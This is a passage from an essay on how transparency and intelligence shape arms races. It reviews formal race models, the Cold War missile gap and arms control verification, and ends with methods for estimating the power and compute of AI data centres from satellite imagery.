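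Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its invention works 70 per cent of the time and causes a disaster for everyone the other 30 per cent. The teams also feel some enmity towards each other, ranging from zero, where a team does not mind who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

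If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of one. With an enmity of one and a lead of 0.8, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 to stop the second team from overtaking it, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take risks. If no team knows even its own capability, cutting corners is less attractive because a team cannot tell whether it needs to.

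The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher maximum capability means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
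| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Whether it is safer for teams to know both capabilities or only their own depends on the circumstances. When each team knows only its own, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, since a strong team would have won. When everyone knows both capabilities, the danger comes from teams being close in capability, however strong they are. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

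Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome too. The paper calls a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. For example, if one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88 per cent when decisiveness is 10.

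The case for secrecy changes when luck helps decide who wins the race. When states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to take risks and the stronger one has room to be careful. When they learn that they are close, both cut corners, but only as much as a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation, secrecy became the safer option at a decisiveness of 6. With the same settings but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether capabilities are public or secret, so the harm from publicity can be small even when luck plays no part.

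Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the Americans and the British had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would require, and the Americans greatly increased their funding. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the project became more dangerous as its outcome became easier to predict.

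They illustrate the effect of information with four historical cases.

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: lower risk | The ICBM race of the 1950s: higher risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race after Sputnik: higher risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

Sputnik is the best example of public information speeding up a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after the Soviets publicly showed what they could do, and the first American satellite flew four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 without a public test, and its neighbours, who did not know about the weapon, did not start a race.

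The ICBM race is a less convincing example. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took risks because it believed it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its forces. But in their secrecy scenario, a state knows its own strength and nothing specific about its rival's, whereas the Americans had a badly wrong estimate of Soviet strength. The danger in the model is also an accident with a new technology, while the ICBM race mainly produced a large number of missiles. Finally, a state that knows it has a comfortable lead should relax, but the Americans went from about 40 ICBMs in 1961, when they learned that they were ahead, to over 1,000 by 1965.

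Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weak competitors gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, had people play a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. The paper reports that a player's position in the race influenced these choices, even among people who generally disliked risk. Players chose unsafe development less often when it carried a high risk to themselves. This is evidence about individuals in a game, and governments may behave differently.

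### Seeing a rival in time to respond

In both of these race models, each competitor makes one choice and then waits for the result, but real rivals can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while knowledge of safety improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

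The firms race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay, because the rival can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Prompt information lets a firm slow down without fearing that its rival is secretly pressing ahead.

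The outcome in this model depends on how quickly the firms can see each other's progress, just as it depends on the detection rate in Coe and Vaynman's model. In the one-shot models, a competitor uses information about its rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may do more good when states can make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour.

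Even a warning meant to make everyone safer can speed up a rival. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability so that others can prepare defences. The warning is true, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead. Suppose that moving faster is worth 10 to the competitor if the laboratory is ahead and 2 if it is not, and costs 6, including the added risk of an accident. The competitor will speed up if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is ahead is more than 50 per cent, because

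10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6

Ding assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If the lead were out of reach, the same news would discourage it from trying, which agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' result for rivals who are far apart. Even if the competitor speeds up, the warning is not necessarily a mistake. If the laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when the defences are worth more than the added danger from its competitor.

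### What the historical record can test

| Model | When information helps | When it does not | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning against the worst case | The highest plausible figure falls | The truth is worse than the planner feared | Planners base their orders on intelligence |
| Coe and Vaynman | It makes cheating likely enough to fail | Inspectors also expose weaknesses | The state would arm without a deal; there are no false alarms |
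| Armstrong and colleagues | Public knowledge can be safer than secrecy when skill matters little and enmity is low | Rivals find that they are close | The highest score always wins; each team chooses once |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Rivals are far apart, or luck matters a lot | Rivals are close and a small lead is decisive | Capabilities are fixed; each state chooses once |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Each firm can respond promptly to the other | The news arrives late, or the risk of disaster is too low to restrain anyone | Either firm can change speed at once; a disaster ends both firms' profits |
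| Ding | The rival learns that it cannot catch up | The rival learns that it still can | Warnings are always true; only one side has something to disclose |

The Cold War tests the predictions about weapons better than those about accidents. If American planners based their weapons orders on the highest intelligence estimates, those orders should have fallen after September 1961. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about rivals who know their relative positions, competition should have eased while the United States was clearly ahead and intensified as the Soviets caught up later in the decade. Coe and Vaynman predict that the two governments would first limit whatever their satellites could already count, and they use SALT I to test this.

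## Whether transparency lowered the pressure to arm

In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. American orders for missiles then rose, and by 1967 the United States had put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. This buildup is a problem for the view that better information leads governments to buy fewer weapons.

Information about a rival can lower estimates of its strength, lead a government to buy fewer weapons, or make possible an agreement that nobody would otherwise trust. One effect can occur without the others. Satellites clearly lowered American estimates of Soviet launchers in 1961. Their effect on purchases and agreements is harder to judge, because governments had many other reasons for what they bought and signed.

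| Date | American ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | about 40 | 4 |
| 1962 | over 200 (October) | 38 (mid-year) |
| Late 1968 | 1,054 | 896 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,371 |
| 1975 | 1,054 | 1,601 |
| June 1979 | 1,054 | 1,398 |

The United States built launchers fastest while the Soviets had almost none, and added no more while the Soviets overtook it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model would predict nearly the opposite. But launchers were only part of the competition, and from 1970 the United States was adding warheads instead.

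### A thousand Minutemen

In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Robert McNamara recalled learning that the missile gap was false about three weeks after becoming Secretary of Defense. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 they had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. Both men may have remembered more certainty than they had, because in June most of the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. But Gilpatric was also counting megatons and reliability, and the American lead was easier to see by those measures.

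McNamara embarrassed the White House when he told reporters what he had found. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, used the news to attack Kennedy's election.

President Eisenhower's last plans called for around 500 Minuteman missiles. According to The American Prospect, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force wanted at least 2,400, and General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and ICBMs, wanted 10,000. Some of Kennedy's own advisers thought 600 would be enough. McNamara and Kennedy eventually set the limit at 1,000, which angered the military chiefs.

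One thousand missiles is a suspiciously round number and was probably a political compromise. McNamara was already fighting the Air Force over the B-70 bomber. Kennedy had accused Eisenhower of neglecting missiles, so he could not easily buy fewer than Eisenhower had planned. Even arms control could make restraint politically harder. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported that when McNamara defended the nuclear test ban before the Senate in 1963, he assured senators that the United States would maintain or even increase its military superiority.

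The United States also had military reasons for a large force. McNamara said in his 1962 *"No Cities" Speech* that American forces would aim at the enemy's nuclear weapons while holding some missiles in reserve. Under such a plan, every silo that a satellite found became another target, and the Air Force could ask for a missile or two to hit it. The same photographs could therefore lower the estimate of Soviet strength and justify a request for more American missiles.

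Minuteman also replaced older weapons. The American Prospect quotes figures for October 1962 of about 1,500 B-47 bombers, 500 B-52s and over 200 ICBMs, or roughly 2,200, leaving out the first missile submarines. In September 1967 McNamara listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 submarine launchers and about 600 long-range bombers, or 2,256, so the total had hardly changed. But missiles in silos were much more likely than parked bombers to survive an attack, and they were almost always ready to fire. McNamara (1963) told NATO ministers that the number of warheads on alert had more than doubled in two years.

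McNamara's explanation was that he had to plan for Soviet missiles that did not exist yet. This has considerable merit. A Minuteman ordered in early 1962 would enter its silo a year or more later and stay there for many years. The agencies' forecast stopped at mid-1963, but McNamara was ordering missiles for the years after that.

The lower estimate probably helped McNamara reject the Air Force's request for 2,400 missiles. He would have found that much harder if the agencies had still expected 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. If so, satellites may have kept the United States from building over a thousand more missiles, even though the force still grew to twice what Eisenhower had planned. Nobody can check this, because it depends on what McNamara would have done with worse information.

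Some people suspected overbuilding while the missiles were still being installed. In January 1963, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need to Know* suggested that major American policies of the previous ten years had been "safety-first measures" based on inadequate information.

### Gilpatric tells Moscow what Washington knows

On 21 October 1961, a month after the new estimate, Gilpatric told a group of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, and Time printed long excerpts. Gilpatric said that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. He also said that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value, though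 he did not mention satellites.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Gilpatric connected his speech with the Berlin crisis and with discussions in NATO. Khrushchev had been threatening to give East Germany control over access to West Berlin, but he dropped his deadline four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech cannot have caused him to drop it.

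Gilpatric also announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. A Soviet general reading the speech would have learned that the Americans knew they were ahead and planned to extend their lead.

That general had some reason to worry. On 20 July 1961, according to The American Prospect, military and intelligence officials had briefed Kennedy on a nuclear war beginning with a surprise attack in late 1963. The magazine argues that the attacker was the United States. The surviving memorandum is ambiguous on this point. It records Kennedy asking whether anyone had ever assessed the damage from a pre-emptive American attack, which would be odd if he had just been briefed on one. But he also asked about a strike in the winter of 1962, and Allen Dulles replied that it would be much less effective because the United States would have fewer missiles.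 Kennedy was reportedly appalled by the briefing. Still, a weak country knows that a rival who can see its weakness may be tempted to attack while it lasts.

Khrushchev had depended on the Americans overestimating him. After the speech he needed real missiles that could reach the United States, but by mid-1962 he had only 38 ICBM launchers. He had many more missiles that could reach Europe but not America, and in May 1962 he decided to put some of these in Cuba. The plan included 24 launchers for missiles with a range of about 1,100 nautical miles and 16 for missiles with about twice that range. These 40 launchers would have roughly doubled the number of land-based Soviet launchers within range of the United States.

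It is plausible that Gilpatric's speech encouraged Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened up what the West called the balance of power. But he also wrote that he wanted to protect Cuba, which the United States had tried to invade through Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to subvert. He resented the American missiles in Turkey too. He had always known how few ICBMs he had, but he learned from Gilpatric that the Americans knew it too and would say so in front of his allies. That probably made the deployment more attractive, but he might well have sent the missiles anyway.

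The speech is even harder to blame for the later Soviet build-up. The Soviet government approved the development of two ICBMs that made up much of the force, the SS-9 in April 1962 and the SS-11 in March 1963. Both decisions followed the speech, but the United States was also building Minutemen at the time, and the second decision came after the Soviet retreat from Cuba. After that retreat, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. If a single event persuaded Moscow that it needed a large force, it was more likely the Cuban crisis than the speech.

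Washington could have corrected Khrushchev more quietly. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007) lists a CIA memorandum of 1 November 1961 responding to a State Department official who wanted to show Soviet officials an example of Corona photography. The security officer who wrote it objected that this would do "grievous damage" to intelligence collection. Richelson points out that the officer offered no evidence beyond the great effort already spent on secrecy. The State Department official's reasons are unknown. A private showing might have spared Khrushchev some humiliation, though he would still have known that his bluff had failed.

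### What Johnson and McNamara said in 1967

In March 1967 President Johnson defended the cost of the space programme in informal remarks to an audience in Tennessee. The NRO memorandum *Security and Space Reconnaissance* (May 1967) quotes one magazine's version of what he said about satellites: "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has." In the longer version that historians usually quote, he added that before the satellites Americans had been building things they did not need to build, but he did not say which. Because he was defending the programme's cost, he had a motive to make the savings sound large.

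McNamara made a more careful claim in his San Francisco speech that September, in a passage missing from abridged versions. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more accurately what forces Moscow was *planning*. He still defended the 1961 decisions as justified by what he knew then.

McNamara's statement was about information that satellites could not supply, since a camera in 1961 could not photograph a Soviet plan for 1967. It therefore does not show that satellites reduce arsenals, although people often cite these statements together as proof that they do.

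While McNamara was explaining that the Americans had once overestimated future Soviet forces, they were underestimating them. In a draft memorandum to Johnson, he had forecast 600 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers for the fiscal year ending in June 1968, while the agencies expected 514 to 582. By late 1968 there were 896. More accurate forecasts in 1967 would have given the Air Force an argument for more missiles.

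American policy changed less than the speeches might suggest. McNamara had already fixed the Minuteman force at 1,000 in 1964, and he refused to develop a bigger ICBM the Air Force wanted. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records his view that American forces were "far more than adequate" even after a Soviet first strike, but he did not reduce them. According to a secret American paper held by the National Security Archive, the government planned major improvements to its missiles while keeping their numbers about the same. The most important improvement was MIRVs.

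He also gave way on missile defence. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Nuclear Power* reported that in January he had told senators the United States did not need an extensive system. In June he explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why such defences were destabilising, and the National Security Archive (2021) quotes him that month on "what an insane road we are both following". Yet he ended the San Francisco speech by announcing a light missile defence against China. Few in Washington understood the arms race as well as he did, but he still faced congressional pressure to build the system.

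### Fewer interceptors, more warheads

In 1968 Moscow agreed to discuss limits on missiles. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the text of a 1968 American broadcast, attributes this to McNamara's speech. The word "parity" in the title suggests a better explanation, that the Soviets had almost caught up with the United States.

Coe and Vaynman give more weight to monitoring. They compare SALT I, which succeeded in 1972, with a missile freeze that the two governments discussed without success in 1964. They argue that their theory explains both outcomes, since by 1972 each side could check a limit on launchers without inspectors. During the freeze talks, the Soviets had proposed inspections of declared missiles and missile factories, presumably because they also worried about cheating. But American analysts wrote in 1963 that Moscow objected to inspectors on its territory mainly because they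 might collect information for targeting.

A rival explanation is that a freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, while a freeze in 1972 did not. Both explanations are probably needed. Near-equality in launchers made the Soviets willing to sign, and satellites let the Americans sign without inspections, which Moscow still refused. According to The Space Review, CIA director Richard Helms said in 1972 that confidence in the intelligence estimates had "allowed President Nixon to enter into" the talks. Helms was speaking at the opening of a secret museum display about Corona, where he could be expected to praise it, but the agreement did depend on satellites for verification.

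The ABM Treaty is the best evidence from this period that an agreement based on observation prevented arms purchases. By the late 1960s American intelligence had enough data to conclude that the Soviets were not about to deploy a large and effective missile defence, so the Americans could negotiate without fearing that they were already behind. The treaty allowed each country 200 interceptors at two sites, and in 1974 the two governments reduced this to 100 at one site. The Nixon administration had planned as many as 12 sites, but the United States completed only one, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976.

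Some of those sites might never have been built anyway. The system was expensive, many scientists doubted that it would work, and in 1969 it survived in the Senate only on a tied vote. The treaty's supporters also wanted it for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of the negotiation, argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. A government can sign a treaty because it expects to compete better under the new rules.

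Competition in warheads continued. The Interim Agreement froze the Americans at 1,054 ICBM launchers, and they still had 1,054 in 1979. But 550 of those launchers now held Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, so the number of ICBM warheads had grown from 1,054 to

504 + 550 × 3 = 2,154

Submarine missiles with MIRVs added thousands more warheads. By common American counts, the total American strategic arsenal grew from roughly 5,700 warheads in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and the Soviet arsenal from about 2,500 to 5,000.

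The Pentagon had decided to deploy MIRVs in 1964, so the freeze did not cause this, but it did nothing to stop it either. A MIRV ban would have been hard to verify, as the NRO had found when it tried to distinguish warheads from film capsules, but lack of interest was at least as important an obstacle. In 1970 the Americans offered a ban with on-site inspections, which they knew Moscow would reject. The Soviets offered to ban production but not testing, which would have let them catch up. The Space Review reports that an Air Force officer attached to the NRO feared that a test ban would stop only the United States, since Congress would not pay for secret tests. American MIRVs entered service in June 1970, and neither government was prepared to give up MIRVs for long enough to find a way to verify a ban.

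### Why the arsenals shrank after 1987

The INF Treaty led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles by 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Long-range forces then fell much further.

| Date and method of counting | American strategic warheads | Soviet or Russian strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990, START I rules | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| December 2001, START I rules | 5,949 | 5,518 |
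| February 2011, New START rules | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| February 2018, New START rules | 1,350 | 1,444 |

Part of the drop between 2001 and 2011 came from the new counting rules, particularly the one that counted each bomber as one warhead. The cuts were still very large, and they came in the same decades as the most intrusive inspections in the history of arms control. That timing alone is not enough to establish that the inspections caused the cuts.

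The sequence of events suggests that political change came first. Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s and succeeded in 1987, although satellites had not changed enough in between to explain the difference. Coe and Vaynman use these negotiations as a second test of their theory. The most visible change was that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In September 1986 his government accepted on-site inspections of military exercises in Europe, and a year later it accepted American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant. Earlier Soviet leaders had refused such inspections for forty years.

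Gorbachev also needed to save money. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite independent scholars who put Soviet military spending in the late 1980s at 15 to 17 per cent of national output. After 1991 Russia inherited old missiles and very little money to replace them. When New START took effect in February 2011, Russia already had fewer deployed warheads than the treaty's limit of 1,550, so it did not have to remove any.

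The strongest evidence that arms reductions do not require inspection comes from the autumn of 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The pledges covered many thousands of warheads, and neither government agreed to let the other verify them. In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty limiting each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. It had no verification rules of its own, although START I inspections continued until 2009.

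Two governments that wanted to disarm could do it quickly without inspectors. But Western governments have never been able to establish how fully Russia carried out its 1991 promises, and Russia still has many short-range weapons. Inspections mattered more once trust had gone and governments wanted to know which weapons remained.

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its terms provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Continuing the inspections might not have saved the treaty, because inspectors at the old declared sites might not have found a new missile developed elsewhere.

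### Force levels without exchanged data

Since 2023 the United States and Russia have had to assess each other's warheads without inspections, notifications or databases. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the State Department still found, in successive reports, no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty limits. Using American intelligence, the department judged in its report on 2024 that Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the time.

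The analysis was impressive, but "may have exceeded" would be weak support for a formal accusation. The more serious uncertainty is how many warheads each country could add, because many existing missiles carry fewer than they can hold.

| Weapons | Warheads the United States could add | Warheads Russia could add |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 in practice | 200–300 |
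| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

An American planner who assumes the worst about Russian missiles has to allow for 600 to 700 more warheads than the old limit, even if Russia builds no new launchers. A Russian planner has to allow for 800 to 900 more American ones. The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months because each would have to return to port.

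American officials have talked about expansion more than they have carried it out. In late 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended a range of options for enlarging the nuclear force. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a White House official, said the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years if its adversaries did not change course. The Biden administration did not order an increase in its nuclear guidance that year. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work after 1 March 2026 towards reopening submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START.

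The day after New START expired in February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that the United States was ready to expand and diversify its nuclear forces "if directed by the President", according to the Arms Control Association. Russia had promised to keep to the old limits only if the United States showed restraint, and the Shenzhen summit that November produced no agreement on reductions.

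Both countries therefore continued to show restraint for at least the first three years after the data exchange ended. They had designed their modernisation programmes around the New START limits, and the American programme was already late and short of workers. It is too early to conclude that the data had been unnecessary, because a government that grows suspicious of its rival still needs years to build more silos and submarines.

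An American build-up might also have causes other than the loss of Russian data. Much of the argument for one is about China, which has been adding missiles and has never exchanged such data. Better information about Russia might make an American planner less worried about Russia without changing his view that the United States needs more warheads because of China.

### What consent added

The United States counted Soviet launchers mainly by observing them without Soviet consent. Corona had corrected the missile-gap estimates long before Moscow promised not to interfere with American satellites. That promise did not improve the photographs, but it made satellites safer to rely on for a treaty that would last for years.

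Consent mattered much more for counting warheads. A limit of 1,550 that counted the warheads actually on missiles would have been hard to defend in the Senate without declarations and inspections. The exchanged data also left military planners with less uncertainty to hedge against. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces, told senators in 2010 that without New START the United States would quickly lose some of its insight into Russian forces, and that its planning and hedging would become more complex and more costly. He was arguing for the treaty, but his testimony carries some weight because commanders do not usually offer reasons why they might need fewer weapons.

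His testimony is among the clearest evidence that exchanged data could reduce the pressure to arm, but it shows only what a commander expected. Nobody has identified a missile or submarine that the United States declined to buy because of a Russian database. The strongest case of a cancelled purchase is still the B-52s that the White House refused to buy after the U-2 flights of 1956, which the Soviets had tried to stop.

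Suspicion can grow when nobody has agreed to admit inspectors, as a recent dispute over nuclear testing shows. In February 2026 American officials accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association, international monitoring stations had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the stations, said that this data alone could not establish the cause. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow on-site inspections that could help settle the question, but it has not entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. President Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis".

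## What can be seen of a rival's AI programme from outside

American analysts could count Soviet ICBMs because each one needed a silo, which took about a year and a half to build and had no civilian use. The closest equivalent in an AI programme is a large data centre, a group of buildings full of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a new model may occupy tens of thousands of these chips for months. The chips use so much electricity and give off so much heat that much of the power and cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

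An outsider can estimate the size of a rival's data centres, the power they can draw, the number of chips the rival has bought and the ability of the models it releases. None of these directly measures how capable the rival's best model is today, which is what the outsider most wants to know.

### Ajman and Memphis

In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined how much an analyst can learn from commercial and free satellite pictures. It covers a data centre under construction at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus, a working one in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI.

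The analyst compared pictures of the Ajman site from May 2024 to November 2025 with the announcements of its builder, Khazna. On 15 October 2024 Khazna said that it had broken ground. A free picture from the day before confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth at a resolution of ten metres, roughly that of the first Corona film. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but a sharper picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by September 2025, but by April it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026.

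According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the pictures were still a better guide to the schedule than the press releases. A rival that believed the original date would have expected 100 megawatts of new computing capacity more than a year too early. A company may exaggerate its progress just to impress customers, but the effect on a nervous rival could be similar to that of Khrushchev's boasts.

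The analyst identified the parts of a finished site in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of 8 megawatts and one of 150. A third looked about as big as the larger one, so the analyst inferred another 150 megawatts. The utility's figures confirm this, although it had published them before the study appeared. Overhead pictures also exposed a breach of a numerical limit when photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at a site where, according to the study, xAI had permits for 15. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite picture from October showed 12.

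Neither case tests whether an analyst could find a data centre that nobody had announced. According to the study, this probably isn't feasible, because the main hall can look like any other large building and smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial premises. This is a serious difference from the missile gap. Once Corona had photographed a stretch of forest clearly, the agencies could rule out an ICBM complex there, but an analyst with a clear picture of an industrial district can't rule out a data centre with the same confidence.

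Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of large data centres, has had some success in searching for them, though in one case described in its *Methodology*, the researchers already knew which county to search. They had read that Amazon had built data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so they looked there for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

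Construction gives rivals some warning. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A Soviet missile complex took at least two years in 1961. However, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the fastest builder so far finished a data centre in about four months. Finke therefore recommends requiring states to give four months' notice before leaving an AI treaty, so that the other parties have time to respond.

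### Counting fans

Epoch AI estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the coolers shows roughly how much computing equipment the owner means to run. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the size and number of the fans, Epoch's model calculates that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit for the building gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers reckon that three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

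144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Other estimates are less exact. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its figures for computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Where it could compare the cooling model's results with other estimates, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of those estimates. But Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those cases, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs. When Epoch's researchers first studied a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. That would supply about 1.5 million American homes, by the comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

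Researchers can often catch such mistakes in the United States, where local governments publish building and air-quality permits. For one building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. An American studying a Chinese site will usually have fewer documents to check against, so the error is probably larger. A Chinese analyst studying Texas can read the same permits as Epoch, an advantage similar to the one the Soviets had in 1955.

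Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, but the site may be using less, and ordinary images don't show how fast the fans are turning. The Federation of American Scientists suggests adding thermal cameras, which detect heat from roofs and coolers. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution, sharp enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings.

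### From megawatts to chips

Colossus can show how an estimate of power becomes an estimate of compute, the chips and machine time available for training and running models. Epoch's calculations give the site a total capacity of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure is 300. Turning megawatts into chips takes several assumptions:

1. Some of the power goes to cooling and other overheads. Epoch normally assumes that a site needs 1.4 watts at peak for every watt of computing equipment, or 1.2 if it belongs to a giant such as Google. At 1.4, Colossus has between 143 and 357 megawatts for computing.
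2. Each chip needs memory, networking and other equipment around it. Epoch worked out from a recent Nvidia server that this multiplies the chip's own power by about 1.74. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 700 watts, so each H100 would need 1,218 watts.
3. The site is full, and all its chips are of one type.

If that type is the H100, the lowest estimate is

143,000,000 / 1,218 ≈ 117,000 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 uses up to 1,200 watts but does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100, so the same site would hold fewer chips and provide more compute. Analysts express a site's total compute as the number of H100s that would match it.

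| Total site power | Power for computing | Chips, if all are H100s | Chips, if all are B200s | The B200s as H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 143 MW | 117,000 | 68,000 | 171,000 |
| 300 MW | 214 MW | 176,000 | 103,000 | 257,000 |
| 500 MW | 357 MW | 293,000 | 171,000 | 428,000 |

The published figure for Colossus is 200,000 chips, which falls within the range for H100s. An observer who did not know the chip type would have to allow for anything from 117,000 to 428,000 H100-equivalents. That range is proportionally somewhat wider than the 10 to 25 launchers in the American estimate of September 1961.

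The range widens again when the observer estimates how large a training run the site could support. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the owner devotes every chip to one training run for 90 days, and the chips achieve 30 to 40 per cent of their rated speed, the run would use between 5 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations. But if the owner spends nine-tenths of the machine time answering customers' questions, the low figure falls to 5 × 10²⁵. The same photographs are therefore consistent with training runs that differ by a factor of about 50, and most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how the owner uses the building.

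An outside observer may not know who is using a data centre. AI companies rent much of their computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret contracts. Epoch lists Google's AI laboratory as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry as speculative.

### More from the same power

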